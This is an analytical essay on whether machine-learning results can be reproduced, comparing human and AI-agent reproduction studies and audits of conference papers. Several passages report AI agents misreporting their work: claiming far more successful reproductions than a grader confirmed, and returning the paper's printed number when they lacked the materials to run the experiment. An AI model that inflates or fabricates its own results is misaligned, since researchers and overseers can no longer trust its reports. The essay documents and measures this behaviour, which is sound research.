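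The examples are also weaker than they look. Readers can discover that a paper and its code differ only if the code is public. Without word2vec's code, people who failed to reproduce its results would have known that something was missing but not what. The explanation missing from the Adam paper would have been missing whether or not the code was available. Pressure on authors to clarify their papers works only if they respond, and about half of the authors Raff emailed never did.

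Raff and Farris present their paper as opinion and say they don't know how to design a good experiment on withheld code. They want conferences to accept research on reproducibility itself and to tell reviewers how to judge it, instead of relying on intuition about what helps reproducibility. They don't oppose releasing code.

### Working with the authors' code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. Of the other 22, seven had public code and data and 15 had public data only. The team spent up to 40 hours on each paper, using the original code where it existed and writing the rest themselves.

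| Outcome | Code and data shared | Only data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
| Failure | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |
| Success or partial success | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

Most of the headline figures are correct when checked, but some of the wording around them is wrong. The text describes the 33% as "five out of ten studies" when it should be five out of fifteen. Only ten of the data-only papers produced any result, and the rate among those is 50%. According to the abstract, the team reproduced half of the articles included, but the 11 papers they reproduced are half of the 22 they attempted and 37% of the 30 they selected. The table of individual papers in the 2024 preprint doesn't match the totals for five papers, but the table in the published version does.

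Raff's success rate was about 85% for the papers whose authors replied to him. The paper also misreports this as an increase from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors.

The definition of success matters more than any of these errors. Gundersen and colleagues counted each combination of a method and a dataset as one experiment, and called a paper a success if none of the experiments they completed contradicted it. One paper with code counts as a success based on one experiment out of ten, and another based on four out of 18. The team did not complete all the experiments for any of the seven papers with code, usually because it ran out of time or part of the code was missing. The 86% is therefore the share of papers for which at least one result held up, which does not mean that all their results did.

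The 52-point gap is still large, but with so few papers it could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.06. The papers are also unusually influential, with a median of 1,666 citations, so their code may be better than average.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) assessed the documentation of papers at five leading AI conferences and found that the share with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. It then used the success rates of 33% and 86% to estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. The sharing figures come from a count of published papers, but the reproducibility estimate depends on 22 old papers, only seven of which had code.

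Raff found little difference in reproducibility between papers with and without code, while Gundersen and colleagues found a large one. These findings can both be true because Raff tested whether authors who release code also write papers that other people can follow, whereas Gundersen and colleagues tested whether having the code helps. Even a poorly described paper may be easy to reproduce if the code supplies the missing details.

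### Documentation of data and code

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 types of problem that they met in the papers. These problems occurred 69 times in total. The most common was an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented the method or experiment, which affected 12 of the 22 papers.

Attempts to reproduce results tended to fail when a paper had problems with its data. In five papers, the dataset that the authors named didn't match the version available online, and all five attempts failed. All four attempts also failed for papers that didn't explain how the authors had divided the data into training, validation and test sets. Either problem can change the score, because the same method and code give different results on different test sets.

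Problems with a paper's code did not predict failure to reproduce its results. Five papers had code for the method but not for the experiments, and the team at least partly reproduced four of them. The team also reproduced all three papers where it was unclear which version of the code the authors had used. Gundersen and colleagues conclude that code documentation hardly matters as long as the authors share the code.

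The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Only one paper had poorly documented code. More importantly, only papers that released code could have badly documented or incomplete code, and the team succeeded with six of the seven papers that had usable code and data. Code problems were therefore bound to look harmless. The same effect explains why missing random seeds are one of the strongest predictors of success in the team's statistical model, which would otherwise be absurd. The team succeeded with all four papers that didn't specify their seeds.

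The finding about data has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree. Only one paper with code failed, so at least four of the five papers with mismatched datasets came from the data-only group, where two thirds of attempts failed anyway. There is about an 8% chance that five papers drawn at random from that group would all be failures. Data documentation plausibly matters, since there is an obvious mechanism, but this study is only weak evidence that it does.

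The two studies disagree about hyperparameters. Gundersen and colleagues found no link between missing hyperparameters and failure to reproduce, but only six of their papers were missing them. Raff had 55 papers that reported no hyperparameters, and his success rate for them was much lower, so his result deserves more weight, at least for people who don't have the code.

### AI agents with different artifacts

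AI agents can now attempt far more papers than a small team could. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted the papers by what their authors had released:

- "Run" papers (34) have code, data and trained weights, so the agent only has to evaluate the model.
- "Retrain" papers (33) have code and data but no weights, so the agent must first train the model.
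- "Reimplement" papers (33) have no code, so the agent must write it. The data are public.

For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose in advance the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the central claim, and set a tolerance and a computing budget. For example, for a paper that proposes a way to adapt models that handle both images and text, the agent had to obtain an accuracy of 79.42% on a dataset of satellite images. It received the paper, any released artifacts and the target, but no prepared software environment.

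A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each run from 0 to 10 based on its logs and saved outputs. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction, and runs that copied the number from the paper got zero. The agents' own verdicts would have been a poor substitute, because the agents claimed success in 128 runs and the grader confirmed only 73 successes in all. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes, of which the grader's total for that agent was 10. The organisers of a large reproduction challenge at ICML 2026 likewise told their automated judge not to trust agents' reports about themselves.

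Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the automated scores. Their judgments of which runs had succeeded matched the automated grader's with an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the people had also counted 73 successes, about 60 would be the same runs, and each side would have counted about 13 that the other had marked as failures. The grader is accurate enough for comparing groups of papers, but it could well be wrong about a single paper.

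The agent with the most reproductions was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It succeeded with 14 of 34 Run papers (41.2%), 9 of 33 Retrain papers (27.3%) and 4 of 33 Reimplement papers (12.1%). The rates seem to show a steady decline as authors release less, but each rests on only a few successes. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ papers, is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

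The standard error of the difference between Run and Reimplement is √(0.412 × 0.588/34 + 0.121 × 0.879/33), or 0.102. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 19.9 points, on either side of the 29.1-point difference.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run against Retrain | 13.9 | −8.6 to 36.4 |
| Retrain against Reimplement | 15.2 | −3.7 to 34.0 |
| Run against Reimplement | 29.1 | 9.1 to 49.0 |

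For DeepSeek, only the interval for the difference between Run and Reimplement papers excludes zero. The data support the claim that DeepSeek does better when everything is available than when there is no code, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the weights and how much from the code. DeepSeek is also the only one of the four agents whose success rate falls both from Run to Retrain and from Retrain to Reimplement. For each of the other three, the rates for Run and Retrain papers differ by no more than nine percentage points. All four agents did worst on Reimplement papers, where together they succeeded in 13 of 132 runs, compared with 60 of 268 for the rest.

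The agents had different tasks in each group, so even the 29-point gap doesn't estimate the effect of releasing code. Scoring a finished model is much easier than training one, and agents in the Reimplement group had to write a working program from a written description before they could train anything. Even if every author had released everything, the papers in that group might still be harder to reproduce, because they cover different methods and their authors chose not to release code.

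The types of failure varied with what the agent had to do. In the Reimplement group, the most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper (38 of 132 runs). Compared with Run papers, Retrain papers had more runs that followed the method faithfully but ended outside the tolerance (37 of 132, against 24 of 136), and fewer in which the agent measured the wrong released artifact (9 of 132, against 18 of 136). Released artifacts can also be misleading, since for seven papers a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

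Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their budget on average, and most agents stopped long before they had to, so computing power was not the main obstacle. No person tried the same experiments on the same machines, so when a faithful run missed its target, Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent, the paper or chance was the cause. The agents may also have seen the released code during training, which would inflate the results for papers with code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models as agents because of their cost, so its success rates are weak evidence of what the strongest agents can do.

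### Removing code from working repositories

A fairer test of the code's contribution would keep the paper the same and change only how much code is available. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They took four papers that other teams had already reproduced and confirmed that the released code gave the published results. They then deleted the contents of one to five functions (named blocks of code), chosen from 85 that averaged 26 lines each.

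The agent received the damaged repository, the command that runs the experiment and the paper without its numerical results. It had to fill in the missing functions, run the experiment and report what it found. It passed if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced.

| Model behind the agent | One function removed | Two functions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
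| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five functions removed, most models almost never passed. Missing code is so damaging because a single wrong function is enough to spoil the result. Most of the fall from one function to two, which Kim and colleagues call "precipitous", is what simple multiplication would predict. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of restoring any one function and the attempts are independent, it will restore two about 13% of the time and five less than 1% of the time.

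Newer models would presumably score much higher, but the comparison between conditions is still informative. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without access to the paper. With one function missing, it passed 34.1% of the time, almost the same as with the paper, because it could often infer the function's purpose from the surrounding code. As they removed more functions, the agent without the paper fell behind the one with it, and with four missing it never passed. The written description matters most when there is little code to go by, which fits Raff's finding that, working from papers alone, he reproduced clear ones much more often.

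In RECLAIM, the papers with and without code have different authors and describe different methods. AutoExperiment keeps the paper, the data and the authors the same, so a change in the success rate must come from the missing code. However, its results apply to a narrow set of papers, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented repositories and papers that correspond closely to their code. The rest of the program also gives clues about a deleted function, since it still shows what goes into the function and what should come out. When authors release no code at all, those clues are missing, and there may be no working program to recover.

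## What do people and AI agents find when they run or read the released code?

People and AI agents who run or read the released code mostly find that the release is incomplete. In 2026, several groups used AI agents to check machine-learning papers, and one group checked more than 2,000 papers. Some agents ran the code and others only read it. They found a few claims that are clearly wrong. Far more often, they found missing files, experiments that were too expensive to run, and mismatches between paper and code. These problems leave a reported number in doubt without refuting it.

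### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

The largest check was a public contest organised by Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which makes a tool for reproducing papers with agents. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, anyone could pick a paper accepted at ICML, point a coding agent at it and publish a logbook of the commands, outputs and conclusions. The welcome page, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who asked.

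Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, told them to work through a paper claim by claim. If the paper's authors had released no usable code, the agent had to write its own, so the challenge mixes reruns with independent reproductions. The agent had to run at least one realistic experiment on Hugging Face's machines if that was feasible. If it wasn't, the agent could run a smaller experiment but had to label it "toy".

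An AI judge then read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. Under Hugging Face's (2026) scoring, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a toy-scale reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. Participants could also replace a commercial language model with a comparable open one and still get full marks, provided the model wasn't the paper's own contribution. A "verified" claim can therefore mean that the pattern held with another model, not that the participant obtained the number in the paper.

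By the end, 1,221 participants had produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. For comparison, the ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers for its latest edition. Abubakar Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a post on Hugging Face's blog, gives these results:

| Outcome (categories overlap) | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
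| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and small-scale tests. The papers are about a third of the 6,352 that ICML accepted, according to *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026). Participants chose which papers to work on and had a reason to prefer ones they could finish, so the sample isn't random.

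In a reply to ProCreations, the participant who came second, another Hugging Face user recounted the public data and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The claims came from 240 papers, close to Abid's figure of 242. The same model, GLM-5.2, had issued every verdict.

One of the 405 is a mathematical statement that should hold when a setting, α, is at most 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested exactly 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the statement fails. Another participant tried four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, found agreement, and attributed a mismatch at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because the evidence in each supported its conclusion. The user who did the recount points out that a verdict applies to the logbook, not the paper. ProCreations had 267 falsified claims in all. For 142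 of them, another agent had a "verified" verdict on an identically worded claim.

Abid reports that reviewers disproved several of the falsifications, which makes the 23% harder to interpret. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a falsification that the organisers withdrew because the agent had compared two running times in different units.

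Abid lists other problems as confirmed, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes inputs equally long. Abid also lists counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, which shorter experiments had missed. Some authors have confirmed the findings and begun corrections. Of these problems, only the padding error clearly involves a wrong score. The challenge covered theorems as well as experiments, so its falsification rate is not an error rate for benchmark numbers.

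### The SAI audit of ICML's oral papers

SAI, a company that reviews research, audited the 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation, which made up 0.7% of submissions. It published the results in July 2026 in a post called "How much science is verifiable". According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, SAI's agents downloaded the code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims one by one. A paper's score was the share of its checkable claims that the agents reproduced.

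Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and the article doesn't explain the extra one. The agents reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims for 34 papers, and more than 80% for only eight.

Press accounts disagree about the total for those two counts. 机器之心 divides them by the 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, divides them by the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. They can hardly both be right, because then none of the 13 papers with fewer claims would have scored above 40%. Scores were otherwise about the same whatever the minimum number of claims. The correct total is probably 92, because it comes with a specific and sensible inclusion rule: a paper with two claims can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The choice makes little difference, since the shares are 37% and 9% of 92 papers, or 32% and 8% of 105.

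程 also describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong. The agents reproduced 40% or fewer of the claims in each of these papers, and a paper at 40% has a good deal of support.

The median score was between 28% and 30%. It rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had. For example, if agents reproduced six of a hypothetical paper's 20 claims and couldn't properly test another six, the paper's score would be 30% before the exclusion and 43% after it. The other eight claims would be the ones worth investigating, although even claims in this group include some where a missing file or broken dependency hindered the test.

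A score of this kind also depends on how the agent divides a paper into claims, since one table can count as a single claim or a dozen. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve agent runs on four papers. Every run matched all of its recorded targets, but repeated runs on the same paper split it into targets differently and varied in how close they came to the published numbers.

Most of the faults SAI found were familiar, such as code that wouldn't run, incomplete instructions and output that differed from the paper. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Two cases were more unusual. One paper's main claimed advantage was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge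 model, but that model appeared nowhere in the code, and no script could calculate the table.

The first of these looks like a wrong number in the paper, since counting parameters requires no training and involves no chance. But the authors may have uploaded a different version of the model from the one they measured, in which case the paper would be correct and the release faulty.

Money is a serious obstacle to rerunning papers in full. Using Google Cloud's list prices, SAI estimated that a full rerun of one of these papers would cost a median of about $8,900. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. The Hugging Face challenge offered 750 grants of $20 in credit, and the $15,000 total would not have paid for full reruns of two median papers. The comparison is unfair to the challenge, which asked for selected experiments, but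 it suggests how little most participants could have rerun at full size.

SAI has a commercial interest in the outcome because the audit used its own product, SAI Review, and low scores give people a reason to buy it. Chenhao Tan, one of SAI's founders, is a computer scientist whose lab had already built a free AI reviewing tool, as University of Chicago's *UChicago researchers build a tool to help fix peer review* describes. SAI's commercial interest doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but the company decided what counted as a claim, ran the agents and graded the results, and neither press account mentions people checking a sample of the verdicts.

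### Comparing the code with the paper

Reading code takes much less time and computing power than running experiments, and it can expose problems that a successful run would hide. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, a system that reads code for such problems, and tested it on 100 empirical papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Because the papers were chosen at random from the main track of NeurIPS 2025, this is the only one of the large checks whose percentages apply directly to a conference's empirical papers.

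The audit of a paper goes as follows:

1. An agent inspects the repository and compares the paper's claims with the code that is supposed to support them.
2. For each result it traces, the agent looks for the code that produces that result.
3. It records every discrepancy with the exact places in the paper and the code, so that a person can look them up.
4. Where possible, it writes a small program to confirm the discrepancy. About half of the findings have such a check.
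5. A separate verification pass tries to refute the findings, and AuditOwl reports those that survive.

A check under step 4 doesn't need to repeat any training. For example, it might load a configuration file and print a setting whose value differs from the one in the paper.

Iversen and colleagues retrieved code for 87 of the 100 papers. AuditOwl flagged 609 discrepancies in these, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or code that does something different from what the paper describes. It also found many ordinary bugs and some serious methodological flaws.

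AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. This is a strict criterion. If authors included the code for any given result 90% of the time, independently of the others, a paper with 20 results would have a complete set only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The 8% figure is therefore consistent with authors releasing most of their code and leaving out a plotting script or an extra experiment, but also with much bigger gaps. An agent can also overlook code that exists.

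Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect and twelve (10%) either incorrect or trivial. The 95% interval for the share of incorrect findings is about 0.2% to 6%, so a reader can generally trust that a discrepancy AuditOwl reports is real. The check didn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed, or whether the real ones changed any scores. Finding out whether a score changed would require correcting the code and running it again.

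In *ReproBridge* (2026), agents made the same kind of comparison but wrote down what the paper requires before looking at how the code does it. This order makes it harder for an agent to interpret a vague sentence in the paper to match the code. The agents recorded 238 contradictions, and separately counted 44 cases where the implementation was absent and 11 where the paper didn't specify the detail. A looser audit might have counted both groups as mismatches. High-severity contradictions affected 25 papers.

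A typical example is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments during training. If the paper gives 0.0001 and the code uses 0.001, the mismatch is easy to spot and may explain why an independent reproduction failed. It doesn't mean the reported score is wrong, because the authors may have used the setting in the code and mistyped it in the paper.

### Problems that users report

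People who download research code often report problems as "issues" on the repository's GitHub page. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used these issues as a record of what goes wrong in practice. They started from 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, looked up the repositories, and used a language model to pick out the issues about reproducibility. This left 7,553 issues from 1,149 papers.

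They sorted the issues into four kinds: code that crashes immediately, code that crashes late, a "silent wrong setup" and a "silent wrong number". In a silent wrong setup, the experiment differs from the one in the paper, or the release is inconsistent, and no error message appears. This was the largest group at every conference, making up 52% to 59% of the issues. A test of whether the code runs, like the one Chu and colleagues applied to safety benchmarks, would miss many of these problems.

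The 1,149 papers are 9% of those accepted, but the true share with problems must be higher, because someone has to try the code, get stuck and bother to report it before an issue appears. Repositories that nobody uses have no issues, and a few popular ones have a great many.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents could predict the issues. An agent received the paper and the repository, in most cases as it stood just before a user reported the problem, with the change history removed and no internet access. It couldn't run anything. It had to list likely problems in order, and GPT-5.5 compared the first ten with the real issues. An exact match meant the same problem with the same trigger. A related match could be looser, such as two different files missing from the same set. The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, scored as follows on ICLR 2026 papers:

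| | Exact match | Exact or related match |
|---|---|---|
| Individual issues found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one issue found | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Papers with every issue found | 34.8% | 65.6% |

The headline figure of "about 90%" is the most favorable in the table. The relevant figure for pinpointing a given problem is 25.4%. GPT-5.5 was both the best-performing model and the judge, which may have raised its score.

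The false positive rate of 3.5% needs similar care. Li and colleagues took 150 issues that the repositories' owners had fixed, gave the agents the repaired code and counted how often they still reported the old problem. A false alarm about anything else didn't count. More reassuring is their manual review of 89 papers with a single known issue, where the agent's top finding was something different. All 89 findings had concrete evidence behind them:

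- 27 were mismatches between the documentation and the repository.
- 23 were gaps in the dependencies or software environment.
- 23 were missing or poorly specified artifacts.
- 13 were missing instructions or scripts for the evaluation.
- 3 were mismatches between the paper's experimental procedure and the code.

The agents were worst at finding crashes late in a run and wrong numbers that raise no error. Finding these usually requires running the code and comparing its output with the paper. An audit by the best agent cost $1.26 on average, so a conference could afford to screen every submission for broken releases, but it would learn little about whether the reported scores are correct.

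### Why a run fails

If a paper reports an accuracy of 92.0% and an agent that tries to rerun the experiment reports failure, the paper may be wrong, but there are four other common explanations to rule out first.

The simplest problem is that something is missing. Without the trained weights, the exact data or the evaluation script, the agent can't produce a number to compare with the paper's. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, a survey of code release at five conferences, found that a significant number of papers come with training code but no weights. A missing file is a good reason not to accept the reported 92.0%, but it isn't evidence for a different figure.

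The scale of the experiment also affects what a result shows. An agent that trains on a tenth of the data and gets 85% has measured a different quantity from the one in the paper. If the paper claims that a new method beats a baseline, a win at the smaller size mildly supports the claim, but some advantages appear only at full size and others disappear there. In the ICML challenge, short experiments seemed to confirm claims that longer ones refuted with counterexamples. Agents may also give up with most of their budget unused, as many did in RECLAIM.

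Agents also make mistakes, such as evaluating the wrong released model or confusing milliseconds with seconds. These errors can make a paper's results look better as easily as worse. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark of social-science papers on which agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes returned the number printed in the paper. Similarly, a script in the repository can print a table of saved results without rerunning any experiment. Someone has to read the log to find such errors.

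The grader may also be at fault. Most of these projects use a language model to decide whether an attempt succeeded, based only on what the agent recorded. The 405 split verdicts in the ICML challenge came from a single judge that was apparently working as intended. A grader may also apply too tight a tolerance. If the score varies by half a point between seeds, 91.6% is a success, but a rule that requires exactly 92.0% would reject it.

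If none of this applies, the most likely explanation is that the reported number is wrong. The evidence is strongest when the agent used the authors' data, settings and evaluation code at full size, several seeds gave similar results that differ from the reported number by more than normal variation, and someone can point to the cause. The padding error in the ICML challenge is convincing partly because its mechanism is known. When possible, the last step is to ask the authors, who may know of a setting they never wrote down.

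Dong and colleagues built this last step into an audit of 36 papers accepted at a small conference, STAI-X 2026. For every experimental table and figure, authors filled in a checklist with the command that produces it, the expected output, the tolerance, the running time and any part that outsiders can't reproduce. One agent ran what it could, and a second used the checklist to decide whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything. People approved each request before it was sent to the authors.

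| Result of the agent's check | Tables and figures | Authors needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 85 | 17 (20%) |
| Successful | 48 | 3 (6%) |

For 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks, the auditors saw no need to contact the authors. A check can fail without anyone having made a mistake, for example because the data are private or training takes very long. Unsuccessful checks were still about three times as likely as successful ones to require action from the authors. The 20 requests for action concerned only ten papers and included missing implementations, execution errors and discrepancies with the paper. The authors responded with new code, extra materials or explanations, and the reviewers closed all 20 requests, although in some cases nobody had verified a full reproduction.

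This is the best evidence that a failed run usually has an innocent explanation, but it depends on what the authors declared. When Dong and colleagues repeated audits with blank checklists, the agents' decisions changed. Authors who declare a result only partly reproducible get fewer questions about it, and the number remains unchecked, right or wrong.

### How many of the numbers are wrong?

None of these studies measured the share of wrong numbers, but some of them limit what it could be. Let c be the share of results that a check confirmed, x the share it contradicted and u the share it left unresolved, so that c + x + u = 1. If every verdict is correct, the true share of wrong results, w, must satisfy

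x ≤ w ≤ x + u = 1 − c

The lower limit assumes that all the unresolved results are right, and the upper limit that they are all wrong. Applied to the three checks that ran code, this gives:

| Check | What w refers to | Confirmed | Highest possible w | Share with a specific sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML challenge | Papers with at least one wrong claim | 12% | 88% | 23%, much of it disputed |
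| SAI | Claims in a paper with the median score | 28–30% | 70–72% | No figure |
| STAI-X | Tables and figures | 34% | 66% | 15% |

The STAI-X row counts the 45 successful checks that raised no concern as confirmed and the 20 requests as signs of trouble. For SAI, the higher median after exclusions only shows that, in a typical paper, at most 50% to 58% of the claims the agents could properly test were wrong. It doesn't lower the limit for the whole paper.

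The upper limits are high because so much went unresolved, and they are not estimates. If all 242 papers with conflicting results are among the roughly 510 with a falsified or contested claim, about 270 papers without conflicting results remain, or 12% of the papers in the challenge. Even this lower limit is weak, because many claims had only one attempt, and the disputes elsewhere suggest that a second attempt would have overturned some of the falsifications. The errors that authors have confirmed are beyond reasonable doubt, but they affect only a handful of papers.

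The logbooks of the top two participants show how the formula can give false precision. The winner had verdicts on 1,941 claims, of which 1,770 were verified and 160 falsified, so the formula puts w between 8.2% and 8.8%. For ProCreations it gives 13.7% to 16.9%, which doesn't overlap with the winner's range. The participants probably chose different papers, and they were averaging nearly 19 logbooks a day under rules that rewarded definite verdicts. Their verified shares of 91% and 83% also seem surprisingly high, given that nobody verified a single claim in 49% of the challenge's papers.

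AuditOwl and ReproRepo don't put limits on w, because their agents never compared a new result with the published one. ReproRepo suggests that wrong numbers are a minority of user complaints, since more than half of the issues are incorrect setups that raise no error, and the rest are split between wrong numbers and two kinds of crash. But users may not notice wrong numbers, or someone who gets 91% instead of the published 92% may blame their own computer and not report it.

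Narrowing the range would take two kinds of work. Full-size runs on a random sample of papers would shrink the unresolved share, at a cost of thousands of dollars per paper by SAI's estimates. Having a different agent repeat every test that contradicted a claim, then showing the result to the paper's authors, would make the lower limit trustworthy. The second is far cheaper because it covers only claims that have already failed.

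## Can a result be reproduced exactly and still mislead?

Yes, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in the original experiment's design, so the code can return the published number even when the paper's conclusion is wrong. The usual causes are a weak baseline, data leakage, a lucky choice among many runs, or an unrealistic assumption, none of which triggers an error message. AuditOwl found serious methodological flaws in some NeurIPS 2025 code by reading it, but an agent that only ran the code and compared scores could have marked the affected claims as verified.

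### Weak baselines

Researchers who neglect their baselines report larger improvements over them, and the neglect needn't be deliberate. They know their own method best and have every reason to keep adjusting it, but they may copy the baseline's score from an older paper.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) measured the effect in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, a study of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They examined 18 deep-learning methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Reproduction mainly required working code and at least one of the original datasets. Simple methods, such as recommending what users with similar histories liked, could often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

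A reader who trusted these papers because their code worked would therefore have been wrong about most of them. The sample is small and comes from one specialty in the late 2010s, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere, but the problem also occurs outside recommender systems. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects other cases. An ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper claimed that a way of condensing datasets could train accurate models while protecting privacy. Critics replied that it gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard method. Another paper, from 2024, reported that a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) beat a widely used one, but the authors had tuned the older optimizer badly. The person who noticed this posted it on Twitter but never wrote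 it up because he thought the field wouldn't value the publication.

### Data leakage

A score inflated by data leakage can be reproduced exactly. Suppose a model gets 80% of new images right, but a fifth of the test images are copies of training images, which it has memorised and always gets right. Its score will be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84%. Anyone who reruns the code on the same files will also get 84%.

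Leaks can be much harder to spot than duplicate images. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage and examines civil war prediction in detail. Four papers in that field had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

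One of the errors came from filling in missing data. Records on poor or unstable countries have many gaps, and researchers often use software to estimate the missing values from the rest of the table. If they do this before separating the training and test data, and the table includes whether a war broke out, an estimated income figure for a test country can contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A flexible model is better at using this leaked information than a simple one, which may be why the error looked like evidence for complex models.

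In their 2023 review, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list contains papers in which somebody looked for leakage and found it, so it is weak evidence of how common leakage is. Most of these papers apply machine learning to other sciences, where researchers often build their own datasets. Papers that use a public benchmark with a fixed test set avoid some of these errors, though leakage can still occur through duplicates or choices based on the test data.

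### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose a program's scores across random seeds are normally distributed, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. A researcher who reports a single run will report 90% on average. One who runs the program ten times and reports the best score will report about 91.5% on average, because the highest of ten scores lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best of two runs adds an average of 0.56 points, and reporting the best of a hundred adds 2.5.

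Reporting only the best run can make a new method look better than an equally good baseline. If the best of ten runs of the new method is compared with one run of the baseline, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method comes out ahead 10 times out of 11. If the paper publishes the winning seed, a rerun will give 91.5% again, provided the software and hardware behave identically. Only runs with new seeds would show that the usual score is 90%.

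A researcher who tries 20 hyperparameter settings for a new method and two for the baseline gives the new method more chances to score well by chance, even if no setting makes any real difference. Choosing the setting on separate validation data and using the test data only once avoids inflating the test score, but many papers on language models have no validation set and compare settings directly on the benchmark.

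Deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, had this kind of problem for years. Runs take a lot of computation, so papers often reported only a few. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications and concluded that many of the algorithms weren't the improvements their authors had claimed.

### Small benchmarks and sensitive settings

More recently, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in work on mathematical reasoning by language models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, they found that scores on the usual benchmarks depend heavily on details that papers often leave out, including the random seed, the wording of the prompt, the settings for generating text, and even the hardware and software that run the model.

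Part of the reason is that some of these benchmarks are tiny. AIME 2024, a popular one, consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score from one run to the next is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points. A reported gain of five points from one run of each model could easily be noise. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 2.6 points, which still leaves the separate problem that 30 questions are a small sample of mathematics.

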